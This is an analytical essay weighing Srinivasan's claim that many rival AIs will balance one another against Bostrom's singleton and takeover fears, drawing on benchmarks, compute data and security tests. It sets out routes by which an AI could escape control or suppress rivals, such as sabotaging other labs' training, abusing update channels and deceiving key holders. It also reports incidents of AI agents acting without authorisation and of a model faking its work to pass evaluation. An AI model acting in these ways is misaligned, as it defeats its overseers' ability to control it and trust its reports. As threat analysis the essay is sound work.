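# Balaji Srinivasan's claim that AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic

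## What Srinivasan claims, and the fear of a single all-powerful AI that he rejects

"AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic" is a slogan of the investor and writer Balaji Srinivasan. It means that once AI becomes very capable, many strong AI systems will hold power, each serving a rival country or community, and no single system will outgrow the rest and take control of the world. Srinivasan is a former chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and a former general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He also wrote *The Network State*, a book about online communities that grow into countries, and most of what he says about AI reflects a concern with rival communities.

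Srinivasan concludes from this picture that no single AI will rule and that AI will not kill or subjugate humanity. He does expect AI to cause massive economic disruption and ruin whole professions, but he considers this different in kind from the end of the world.

### The singleton

Much of the vocabulary of the view he attacks comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His essay *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory.

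Bostrom's definition of a singleton covers a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and a superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten or thwart. It also includes a world whose advanced cultures all hold the same basic values, because together they would act as one agency. The number of AIs therefore does not settle whether a singleton exists, since a thousand AIs that answer to one authority would together form one.

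Bostrom thought a singleton was plausible if one agency gained a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology, then used that lead to stop everyone else from catching up. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he called such a lead a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority, technological or otherwise, to take complete control of the world.

Recursive self-improvement was supposed to produce the lead. AI research is mental work, so an AI that does it well helps to build a better AI, which does it better still, and each round may take less time than the last. Suppose two laboratories follow the same path three months apart. If AI improves only modestly in three months, the leader has a somewhat better product. But if three months is enough to go from an AI that matches a competent researcher to one far beyond any human, the same lead could be decisive.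 The danger depends on both the length of the lead and the speed of improvement. People in the field call very fast improvement of this kind a fast takeoff, or "FOOM".

The last part of the fear is misalignment, meaning that the AI pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. The standard example is an AI that is told to make paperclips and turns the whole world, including people, into paperclips. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, uses "AI monotheism" for the idea that one agent gains a decisive strategic advantage through rapid self-improvement. In that scenario, the makers have to get the AI's goals right on the first attempt, because nobody could correct it afterwards.

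Bostrom wrote that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. A good one could end arms races and other contests that a world of many independent powers may be unable to stop, but if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it. He thought it more likely than not that one would form eventually, but he gave no date, so the existence of many evenly matched AIs in any particular year does not refute his prediction.

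### From the first posts to the slogan

Srinivasan made the argument well before he published the essay that carries the slogan. His earliest statements in this record are two posts on X from 19 and 21 November 2023, dated from the numbers in their links. The record has only a reader's summary of them, in a comment on Tomas Pueyo's newsletter, Uncharted Territories. According to that summary, Srinivasan argued that China's existence alone means at least two AGIs (artificial general intelligences, AIs that can do most mental work at least as well as people). He also argued that the physical world offers enough friction to keep the first superintelligence from taking over before others arise to counterbalance it. He saw the best hope of solving alignment in several open-source AGIs that compete and also cooperate. And he expected that by the time an AGI arrives, cryptographic keys that even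 an AI could hardly break will probably protect everything that matters. In his reply, Pueyo called this "the polytheistic argument" and rejected it, arguing that an AGI could get a great deal done in the physical world through purely digital means.

OpenAI's board had just dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. That week, *What OpenAI shares with Scientology* (Farrell, 2023) also linked the dismissal to religion.

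Three weeks later, on 11 December 2023, Srinivasan set out the view at length in *Balaji Srinivasan on Polytheistic AI, Human-AI Symbiosis, and Prospects for AI Control*, an interview with Nathan Labenz on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. "We're all gonna have our own AI gods", he told Labenz, and there would be a "war of the gods". He expected at least an American and a Chinese AI, with an Indian one to follow. He also divided the world into three technological camps: the American, the Chinese, and a decentralised one for people who don't want to bow to either Washington or Beijing. He thought American AI might split by party, with Elon Musk's Grok as "Red AI" and the models of OpenAI and DeepMind as "Blue AI".

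Srinivasan argued that these gods depend on their believers, and he compared the engineers who keep an AI running to the priests who look after a temple. He described AI as "amplified intelligence", a tool that strengthens the person who directs it. When Labenz asked him to imagine an AI as capable as Elon Musk that anyone could copy at will, Srinivasan said this was his own polytheistic scenario, as long as one remembered the human at the keyboard. He was happy with the result, which would be another twenty or thirty Musks, each a person with an AI.

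Srinivasan's old firm released the podcast a16z's *Balaji Srinivasan* (2025) on 28 July 2025. By then, the contrast had become a framework. The show notes present monotheistic and polytheistic AGI as "competing paradigms" and list a segment on "the End of Fast Takeoff".

The slogan is the title of an essay on Srinivasan's site, *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic*. The essay embeds the podcast, so it was published no earlier than 28 July 2025, and probably in August. Its list of thoughts on AI begins with "there is no AGI, there are many AGIs", using "AGI" loosely for the strong models that existed in 2025. In 2023 Srinivasan had argued mostly from geopolitics, about what rival powers were bound to build. In the essay he relied instead on the observation that many factions had produced models of similar ability and that the best model had no huge lead over the rest. From this he inferred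 that people should expect "a balance of power between various human/AI fusions". David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, made a similar argument in an X post of 9 August, which Axios reported in *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025).

The essay is more qualified than its title: Srinivasan lists economic, mathematical, practical and physical limits on the AI of the day, but grants that they may be overcome in the future. He has continued to hold that people stay in charge. According to the summary of another podcast, a16z's *Balaji on Why AI Raises the Cost of Verification* (2026), he discussed why AI makes everyone a chief executive rather than making chief executives obsolete.

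### Zeus, Hera and the pillar of salt

In the 2023 interview the religious comparison does two different jobs, and they deserve different treatment.

Srinivasan uses the religious comparison partly to explain the fear away. He complained that writing on AI safety is "extremely Abrahamic", meaning that it is shaped by Judaism, Christianity and Islam and owes nothing to Indian or Chinese thought. In Genesis, Lot's wife looks back at the burning city of Sodom and becomes a pillar of salt. He sees the paperclip story as the same tale of a vengeful god, with paperclips in place of salt. He expects many powerful AIs instead, and their nearest Western equivalent is gods such as Zeus and Hera. He also said that secular people who want Washington to regulate AI have replaced God with "GOV".

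A 2024 paper in human-computer interaction also finds a monotheistic bias in talk about AI. It traces the hope of salvation by machine and the fear of obsolescence to Christian ideas about the end of history, especially those of the twelfth-century monk Joachim of Fiore. Its remedy is also called polytheistic AI, but "polytheistic" there means making room for many local traditions. The paper is about whose stories shape the technology, and it does not predict that AIs will be equal in strength.

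Even if this genealogy is right, it does not show that the fear is mistaken, because where a belief comes from does not decide whether it is true. Bostrom's account of how a singleton could form relies on technological leads and the ability to block competitors, and a reader can follow it without knowing the Bible. A critic could equally say that Srinivasan finds many AIs more natural than one because he is at home with Hindu temples and decentralised money, and that argument would be no better.

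Greek religion fits the thesis less neatly than Srinivasan suggests. In the *Iliad*, Zeus boasts that if all the other gods hung on a golden chain and pulled, they could not drag him down, while he could haul them all up, along with the earth and sea. If his boast is true, Olympus had a singleton even though it had many gods.

Srinivasan also uses the comparison to predict who will build AI, and here it has some substance. He describes India as culturally at ease with many gods and many centres of power, and China as used to one government and one leader for a whole civilisation. He sees support for his claim even in the Chinese habit, arguing that China insists on having "root", or full administrative control, over its own version of every important American technology, and so will have its own AI as well. That is a reasonable inference about state behaviour, but it would be just as reasonable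 if neither country had any religion, so his claim still depends on his other arguments.

### The argument in three premises

Srinivasan said in the interview that his points might be clearer as bullets in an essay. The reconstruction below is based on the interview and the 2025 essay, and is not in his words.

1. Closeness: several AIs, in rival hands, stay close to one another in strength.
2. Dependence: each of these AIs goes on needing people to direct it and keep it running.
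3. Balance: the resulting blocs of people and AIs hold one another in check.

If the leading AIs are close in capability, that supports the conclusion that no single AI will rule. Bostrom's definition of a singleton requires the ability to prevent every threat to its supremacy, and an AI cannot do that when unfriendly groups control AIs nearly as strong. This assumes that the AIs remain rivals. If they made a lasting agreement or had the same goals, the world could have several strong AIs and still have a singleton.

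Evenly matched AIs could still cause a catastrophe. When Srinivasan pressed Labenz on how AI would physically kill people, Labenz answered that people have driven many species to extinction, mostly by changing the environment until the animals had nowhere left to live rather than by hunting them down one by one. Humans did this while split into competing firms and states, with no single ruler. Evenly matched AIs competing for land and energy could do the same to humanity. Srinivasan replied that Labenz was describing some people with AI outcompeting other people, which is still what he calls the "normal world". This reply works only if a person directs each AI, so it relies on AI's dependence on people.

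An AI's dependence on people offers them protection. An AI that cannot mine ore, build data centres or repair itself would destroy itself by killing everyone, and the people who maintain it can switch it off. But an AI needs only some people, perhaps a few thousand engineers and technicians. And when one group uses an obedient AI to attack another, dependence does not protect the victims. For that case, Srinivasan's argument requires a balance of power between blocs so well matched and well defended that none gains by attacking. Balance without dependence might not protect people, because AIs that no longer needed anyone might keep a stable peace among themselves that did not extend to humans.

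So the claim that no catastrophe will follow requires dependence or a balance of power as well as similar capabilities. It requires all three to cover both rogue machines and hostile people. In the 2025 essay, Srinivasan infers a balance of power directly from similar capabilities, which is too quick because equal strength can also lead to war.

The premises also depend on one another. In the posts of November 2023, the argument was that friction in the physical world would slow the first superintelligence until others existed. If AIs stopped needing people sooner than Srinivasan expects, the premise of closeness might fail along with that of dependence.

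Srinivasan forecasts that AI will spread whatever Washington decides, because other "tribes" are already paying for their own and the American government is losing its power to bind them. He also thinks the spread is good, a separate claim that someone could reject while accepting the forecast. He argues that "if everybody has 1, then nobody has an advantage on it", and that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, let people search for the inputs that make a dangerous system fail. Labenz, who thought open releases had done good up to that point, asked whether anyone would send every household in the world a laboratory kit for gain-of-function research, the kind that can make viruses more dangerous. Srinivasan agreed that one bad option does not make its opposite good, but answered that the American and Chinese governments were an extremely bad choice of guardian.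 Even if he is right about those governments, his answer does not address whether something so dangerous should be given to everyone.

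## Will several AIs stay close in strength, and who will own them?

Srinivasan expects rival AIs to stay close in strength mainly because they were close in 2025. In *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic*, he also called AI "empirically decentralizing" because many companies were building it, small teams could do much more with the right tools, and good open-source models kept arriving.

David Sacks quoted Srinivasan's remark about convergence in an August 2025 X post that argued the point more fully. He wrote that the leading models had similar benchmark scores and that the companies making them kept overtaking one another with each release, whereas people who feared a rapid takeoff had predicted that the leading model would improve itself and leave the others far behind. He added that the models were specialising, some in coding and some in mathematics, and that none was becoming all-knowing.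 However, he saw no guarantee that this would last, and thought the market might shrink to a few firms once the investment boom ended. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reprints the whole post.

Sacks's best evidence is that AI companies kept overtaking one another. If one company's AI had begun to improve itself very fast, its rivals could not have kept passing it. So Sacks was right that no such takeoff had happened by August 2025, but he had much less reason to conclude that none was coming.

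### How far apart the models are

Fourteen months later the leading models were still close in strength. On 23 October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 on its index of model ability. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all had 53. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58.

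Anthropic took the lead on 9 November with Claude Fable 5.2. It scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) noted in *The Epoch Brief* that the new score was above the trend for earlier reasoning models. But a single release can still erase a lead between these two companies. By the end of November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had joined Fable 5.2 at the top of the index, according to Hong (2026) in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

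Open-weight models are further behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts each open model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached its score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by this count, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI put the average gap since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on its index, up from about three months in its October 2025 estimate.

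The gap depends a good deal on the test. In hacking and other cyber skills, it was six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports a gap of four to seven months on the institute's own cyber tests, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model for a test they have seen, so the private figure is probably more accurate.

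All these figures compare models that the public can use. Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and in the spring of 2026 at least one laboratory, Anthropic, had a clear private advantage. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) explains that Anthropic's engineers were working with Claude Mythos, which outsiders could get only for cybersecurity. A company that uses its best model for months before selling it has a longer lead than public scores indicate. Raschka's method can also slightly overstate the lag, because it counts from the release of a model's weights. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for twelve days before releasing the weights, so the lag was 52 days from the first day of sale, rather than Raschka's 64.

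The difference in computing power is far larger than the difference in scores. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined one of China's largest sites, in Inner Mongolia. They counted cooling units on satellite images to work out how much power the buildings could use. From that and Huawei's chip sales, they estimated that the site was running the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, and Cottier and Bye expect the site to stay far behind until at least 2028. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei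 will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia.

Chinese companies stay within months of the leaders with so much less hardware partly by using American technology. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, lists smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in data centres just outside China, and the outputs of American models, which Chinese firms use to train their own. In November 2026 Washington and the American laboratories moved to cut off all three. Parekh now puts the American lead at nine months, up from three to six. That is hard to reconcile with Raschka's figure of 93 days, unless Parekh's estimate counts unreleased models or assumes the new restrictions will work. But if Parekh is right about how Chinese companies keep up, part of the closeness that Srinivasan observed depends on the leaders being unwilling or unable to stop them from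 using American technology.

### When a lead becomes decisive

If two laboratories move along the same curve and capability doubles at a steady rate, the leader's capability is 2^(lead ÷ doubling time) times the other's, where the lead is measured in time.

| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage with a three-month lead | With a nine-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.19 times | 1.68 times |
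| 5.5 months | 1.46 times | 3.11 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 8 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 512 times |

If capability doubles every year, a three-month lead makes the leader 19% more capable than its rival, which can still compete with it in nearly everything. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes the leader eight times as capable.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares open and closed models using data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of task an AI can complete half the time, in hours of skilled human work. For closed models, that length doubled every 5.5 months. Open models trailed by about 4.4 months, which means closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long. If a closed model can handle a twelve-hour task, an equivalent open model can handle one of about seven hours. Mozilla also found that open models were doubling faster,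 every 3.9 months. At those rates they would catch up in less than a year, though Epoch AI's averages don't show the gap narrowing.

The formula works only on a scale where doubling is meaningful, such as task length. It doesn't work for points on an index, because a model with 174 points is not 3% more capable than one with 169. If the lead and the doubling time are both fixed, the ratio between the leader and the follower stays constant, here at 1.74. A small lead becomes decisive only if the doubling time shrinks and the leader reaches the faster stage first, which is what recursive self-improvement is supposed to bring about.

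The loop may turn slowly. Training a new model commonly takes three to six months, so a laboratory that is four months ahead may finish only one round before its rival starts. Getting more chips and electricity takes months or years, however capable the AI is. Returns also diminish, because each equal reduction in a model's prediction error takes roughly another doubling of resources. But a round could be much shorter if an AI could improve the software around a model without retraining it, or learn new skills while it works.

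Even a leader eight times as capable as its rivals has to turn that advantage into control before they reach the same stage. Winning elections or cornering the chip market would be too slow, because both would take years, but breaking into rival laboratories and quietly corrupting their training runs might take weeks. So the second-place laboratory's security matters as well as the leader's speed. The other laboratories might also combine against the leader, making control even harder.

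On this view, parity in 2025 or 2026 is weak evidence against the fear of a singleton, because people who hold that fear also expect a close race beforehand. If several laboratories believe that the first to build a self-improving AI will win everything, they will spend heavily and stay near one another until one of them succeeds. Srinivasan and his opponents therefore make different predictions only for the period after AI begins to do much of the research on AI.

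### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

In spring 2026, Second Thoughts judged that AI was starting to accelerate its own development, chiefly through coding agents, which split large software projects into tasks and work through them. The essay gives no figure for the effect. Writing code is only part of the work, since a laboratory must also think of good experiments and find the chips to run them on.

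If AI were already speeding up its own development, capability should be rising faster. Scores on Epoch AI's index have climbed more quickly since laboratories added reasoning to their models in late 2024, and Fable 5.2 scored above even that faster trend. Bogaart and colleagues grant that AI's contributions to research could accelerate progress, but they call Fable 5.2's score "just one data point". Models would probably be improving even if AI did none of the research, because the computing capacity the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

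Hong gave six models, including the two at the top of the index, real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Epoch AI studies AI but does not build leading models, so this is indirect evidence about the laboratories that do, and their unreleased models may do better. Still, a model that falls short of that standard is unlikely to be ready to run a research programme on its own.

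At the measured doubling time of 5.5 months, a laboratory three or four months ahead is still in the same class as its rivals, so Srinivasan's premise holds for the AI of late 2026. He has not shown that the doubling time will stay long compared with the gap between laboratories once AI can do the research itself, which the premise would require. His strongest argument on this point, from 2023, is about friction in the physical world, which would slow work on chips and power stations more than work on software.

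### Whose AIs are they?

In a 2023 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Srinivasan argued that China and the decentralised camp would compete strongly with America. China could order its whole population to supply data, and could put robots and drones on the streets without years of argument over permits. The decentralised camp could ignore copyright and train on every film, song and book. He hoped India would host such training, as it had built a drug industry by disregarding Western patents.

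He expected American regulation to hold back the American camp. He thought San Francisco might become "the Xerox PARC of AI", after the laboratory that invented much of modern personal computing but left others to profit from it, and that being far from the city might be an advantage.

So far the opposite has happened. Second Thoughts argued in the spring of 2026 that two San Francisco companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, were setting the course of AI. Only five companies had been able to spend the billions a leading model costs, and three of them had little to show for it. Meta had suffered from dysfunction and leadership changes. Google had invented key parts of the technology but could not keep pace, and some of its engineers reportedly threatened to leave if they had to give up Anthropic's Claude for Google's own tools. Elon Musk's xAI, whose Grok Srinivasan had described as a possible "Red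 AI", could not make use of its Colossus 1 data centre and was handing it to Anthropic.

If this account is right, Sacks's caveat came true sooner than he expected, while the investment boom was still going. OpenAI and Anthropic pulled ahead because success brought them money, customers and talented staff, which brought more success. This began before AI tools could speed up research much, so recursive self-improvement was not the cause. But the two companies now also get to use the best coding agents first, so their commercial lead could help produce the kind of lead that Bostrom worried about.

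There may be more than two strong companies. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, counted four substantial providers of closed models in its review of 2025, and the October 2026 scores put Google level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Moonshot slightly above both. Four or five strong companies would still be a small pantheon, and most of them would be American.

Srinivasan's forecast has held up best on the Chinese pole, which does exist. The decentralised pole is odder. Open-weight models let people use strong AI without asking Washington or Beijing, but somebody has to make them. In the timeline of important releases in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), the entries from February to August 2026 are GLM-5, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, all from Chinese companies. Ergo followed in December from Amazon, one of the largest companies in America. Anyone who has downloaded these models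 can keep them, but getting better ones depends on companies that answer to the two governments Srinivasan's dissidents want to escape.

Srinivasan said in 2023 that India would not compete for first or second place in AI, and no Indian model is among the leaders in Raschka's or Willison's comparisons. Communities elsewhere have built their own AI. Mozilla reports that a public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. These projects are closer than anything from OpenAI to Srinivasan's idea of an AI that serves its own people. However, Mozilla presents them as examples of ownership, and a speech model will not restrain a superpower.

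Srinivasan's test of ownership is whether a community has "root", meaning full control over its version of a technology. By that test, his three poles are less separate than he expected. The decentralised camp depends largely on Chinese companies for its models, and Chinese companies have depended on American chips and the outputs of American models. Second Thoughts suggests that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, progress in China might slow as well. The two American leaders are business rivals, but both are subject to the US government, and most of the world's AI computing power is on US territory. If Washington took control of both companies, their close scores would no longer indicate a balance between rivals, and America's lead over China would be the one that mattered.

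## Do AIs need people in order to act in the world?

Srinivasan argues that even if one AI does pull far ahead of its rivals, it would still need people to do anything outside a computer. In *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic* he describes the AI of 2025 as physically, mathematically and practically constrained. He often argues as if an AI that needs people to mine its ore must also need a person at the keyboard, but these are different needs and may end at different times.

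### Robots and hired hands

In the 2023 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Srinivasan asked Nathan Labenz, "I hit enter. What kills me?" He wanted to know where the actuator was, the part of a machine that moves something, such as a motor or a robot arm. He could think of only two possibilities, a drone under the AI's control or a person whom the AI has talked into violence.

Srinivasan said an AI would need hundreds of millions of internet-connected robots, perhaps a billion, to live without human help. They would have to dig up ore, build generators and data centres, connect them, and fight off anyone who tried to stop the AI. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in the world's factories at the end of 2024, and most of those are arms that stay in one place. The software may improve faster than the number of robots grows. Anthropic's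 *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions "substantial progress on robotics evaluations", but somebody still has to build the robots. This limit still holds, and it will probably outlast the others.

Srinivasan also dismissed two ways around the shortage of robots. Self-copying nanomachines still did not exist decades after books had predicted them, so he suspected an unforeseen obstacle. An engineered virus, he said, would face a human immune system that has evolved to fight new viruses. This second reply is weak, because in the same interview he blamed millions of deaths on a new virus that he thought had probably come from a laboratory. His list of actuators, which included drones and radicalised people, was also too short because it left out viruses.

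If there are too few robots, an AI could use people, but people have interests of their own. Someone who hires another person to act for them can't count on that person to put the employer's interests first, which economists call the principal-agent problem. Srinivasan pointed out that if each of n people may win or lose from a venture, there are 2^n possible outcomes. That makes four for a chief executive and one employee, and 1,024 for a group of ten. In many of those outcomes some people gain at the others' expense, so they have a reason to defect. A hand does what its owner wants because it lives or dies with the owner, and a drone is similar in this respect, but an employee isn't. An AI that tried to command a thousand people would therefore have a thousand principal-agent problems. The few fanatics who obeyed it anyway would resemble a terrorist cell, which the police know how to handle.

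The arithmetic is correct, but it applies equally to every large company, and some of them direct hundreds of thousands of people by paying them. Srinivasan said that employees follow instructions up to a point and refuse only what is extremely against their interest. So the principal-agent problem protects people against an AI that openly orders harm, but much less against one that pays for pieces of work that look harmless.

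Tomas Pueyo made that reply in Uncharted Territories. An AI could open companies, bank accounts and brokerage accounts online, and make or steal money there. It could hire remote workers, send blueprints to a Chinese manufacturer and have the finished goods delivered. Eventually it could have its own factories, starting with ones for general-purpose robots, after which it would no longer need people. Pueyo guessed that all this might take only months, and that by then the AI might have taken over the digital world and got rid of any competing AGI.

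Pueyo gives no calculation for his estimate of "months", which looks too short for building the factories. Chip plants and power stations take years to build, and the plan would have to stay hidden or seem harmless for all that time. But an AI could suppress its rivals long before it had any factories, because breaking into their computers doesn't require robots. This weakens Srinivasan's argument from November 2023 that friction in the physical world gives other AIs time to arise, since that friction hardly slows sabotage.

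### The off switch

Srinivasan complained that people who work on AI safety talk themselves into forgetting that AI can be turned off. An AI needs chips and electricity, and without them it would be as helpless as a brilliant person in outer space. Even if an AI spread from device to device like Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, he said that Apple, Google or Microsoft could wipe it out by sending an update to a billion devices, since only a few companies make the world's operating systems.

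That power to reach a billion devices is also a danger, because an AI that got into a company's update system could use it too. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker reaches people through software they trust and install. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* announces an inquiry into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued such an attack without permission.

Srinivasan considers Bitcoin the closest thing to a program that nobody can turn off, and it survives only because millions of people keep it running. He took this as proof that even a decentralised program depends on people. But it also shows how a program can become impossible to shut down. Bitcoin persists because so many people profit from it, and an AI with millions of paying customers would have the same protection. So would the AI gods Srinivasan forecasts, since their believers would be unlikely to agree to shut them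 down. Washington can't switch off a data centre in Inner Mongolia, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so the more polytheistic the world becomes, the less anyone can rely on being able to shut AI down.

Srinivasan also conjectured that anyone who has a model's weights can always find inputs, "almost like magical words", that make it power down. Researchers at FAR AI, an AI safety organisation, had found a similar weakness in a superhuman Go program, which lost to a simple strategy that any good human player would have seen through. Srinivasan's intuition was that developers could probably make their systems less vulnerable. If they can't, the AIs that people rely on for defence have the same weakness.

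People still own the power stations and data centres, so they can shut down an AI if they recognise it as hostile and can find its copies. Shutdown is much less useful against an AI that hides, or one that too many people want to keep.

### Prompting and checking

In 2025 Srinivasan wrote that in everyday work AI operates "middle-to-middle" and never end-to-end. People write the prompts and check the results, so as AI speeds up everything in between, businesses spend more of their money on prompting and checking. Checking a picture is quick because a person can take it in at a glance, but checking a long stretch of text or code is slow. From this he concluded more broadly that AI is amplified intelligence: "the smarter you are, the smarter the AI is."

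Labenz had already disputed this in 2023. He said a programmer can turn a language model into an agent just by giving it a goal and running it in a loop, where it plans, acts and reads the result. The agents of the time kept getting stuck, but he thought the cause was limited ability rather than a missing component.

He also doubted that the person would always add something. The best chess players were once people, then people working with computers, and now computers alone. Medicine seemed to be going the same way, since a Google DeepMind AI had diagnosed difficult published cases better alone than doctors did with its help. Srinivasan answered that somebody was still typing the prompt, and that a person with a richer vocabulary gets more out of the AI. That may be true of many tasks, but it doesn't explain why the AI did worse when a doctor was involved.

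The best evidence on the practical limit is the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, from 358 freelancers. Human evaluators count how often the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's on the same project. The projects include architecture, animation and data analysis, and half took the professional more than 11.5 hours.

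When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026 the best result was Claude Fable 5's 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic has released stronger models since then, so the share is probably higher now.

Every project on the index still begins with a client's written brief and ends with a human judge, so the score measures how much of the work in between an AI can do alone. Brand and Burnham (2026) warned in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI has automated whole professions. In Hong's trial, no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, which is consistent with that warning.

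Checking has been harder to automate than the work. According to a July 2026 report by the Chinese outlet Xinzhiyuan, the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human judges with AI ones, which overstated GPT-5.5's score almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted faked pictures of a 3D model, and a judge could catch this only by opening the model. AI checking was already useful by then, though. The center's agents worked in pairs, and one inspected the other's work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. The center credited this arrangement with better results.

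*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, the agents employees worked with were putting in six hours for every hour the employees worked. Human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, so employees were building tools to monitor the agents instead.

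Srinivasan was therefore right that costs would shift to checking. But checking doesn't necessarily keep anyone safe. A company checks its agents' output because it wants good work, and if checking gets too expensive, it will check less. An AI pursuing its own goal would not need anyone to approve the result.

Security-test results from December 2026 show that AIs may need little help from people. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The institute had not planted a way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. In April, the first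 model to finish a much easier network did so in only 3 of 10 attempts, the AI Security Institute found.

The test conditions favoured the models. The institute had turned off their safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also reports that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company with alert defenders would be harder to break into. Still, an AI worked towards one goal for most of a day without further prompting, which the agents of 2023 could not do.

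OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability as "Critical" if, among other things, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets "given only a high level desired goal". The company has given GPT-6.2 Astra that rating. When a one-sentence instruction is enough, a novice may get almost as much from the AI as an expert would, and "amplified intelligence" describes the AI poorly.

Agents also don't always keep to what their users asked for. The AI Security Institute disclosed that during a routine cyber test, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. People had started the test, but that did not guarantee they could control the agents. The practical limit has weakened the most of all the limits Srinivasan describes.

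### Chaos and keys

Srinivasan put more trust in mathematics, because a proof holds no matter what machines people invent. He started with chaotic systems, in which a tiny error in measuring the starting point grows exponentially, roughly as e^(λt), where t is time and λ is the rate of growth. Better measurement therefore helps little. If the error doubles every day, an AI that measures the starting point a thousand times more precisely can forecast only about ten days further ahead, since ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Srinivasan suggested that people could deliberately build chaotic systems whose behavior even a superintelligence could not predict.

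This limit is real, but it protects people very little, because they can't forecast chaotic systems either. To win a contest, an AI only has to predict further ahead or sooner than its opponents. Srinivasan said that one has to react to such systems in real time, and computers are good at reacting fast.

His stronger mathematical argument is about cryptography. An AI can fake a photograph, but it can't fake a digital signature without the private key, a secret number that only the signer holds. Srinivasan thought it might take five, ten or fifteen years for the world to have enough drones and robots to be dangerous, and he expected that by then each would obey only the holder of its key. No AI could then seize them all at once. He added that cryptocurrency had already taught hundreds of millions of people to look after private keys, because anyone who loses a key or lets it leak loses money.

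In his 2025 essay, Srinivasan says that AI "provably" can't solve cryptographic equations, which is too strong. Nobody has proved that the codes in common use are unbreakable. Cryptographers trust them because many clever people have tried and failed to break them. He was more careful in 2023, when he said his argument held within the bounds of current mathematical knowledge.

In RSA, an old and still common system, the public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers, and anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. Using publicly known methods, ordinary computers would take far too long to find primes of the usual size, but Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer could do it quickly. In 2024 the US standards agency, NIST, published new cryptographic standards designed to resist quantum computers. Their safety also depends on no person or AI finding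 a better method of attack, so this limit is strong, but no proof guarantees that it will last.

Thieves rarely need to break encryption. Pueyo replied to Srinivasan that cryptography is only as strong as the people who hold the keys, and that an AI that can deceive those people can get the keys from them. An intruder inside a company's network may also be able to use the keys stored there, so the models' success in the network test weakens Srinivasan's argument even if the encryption is secure.

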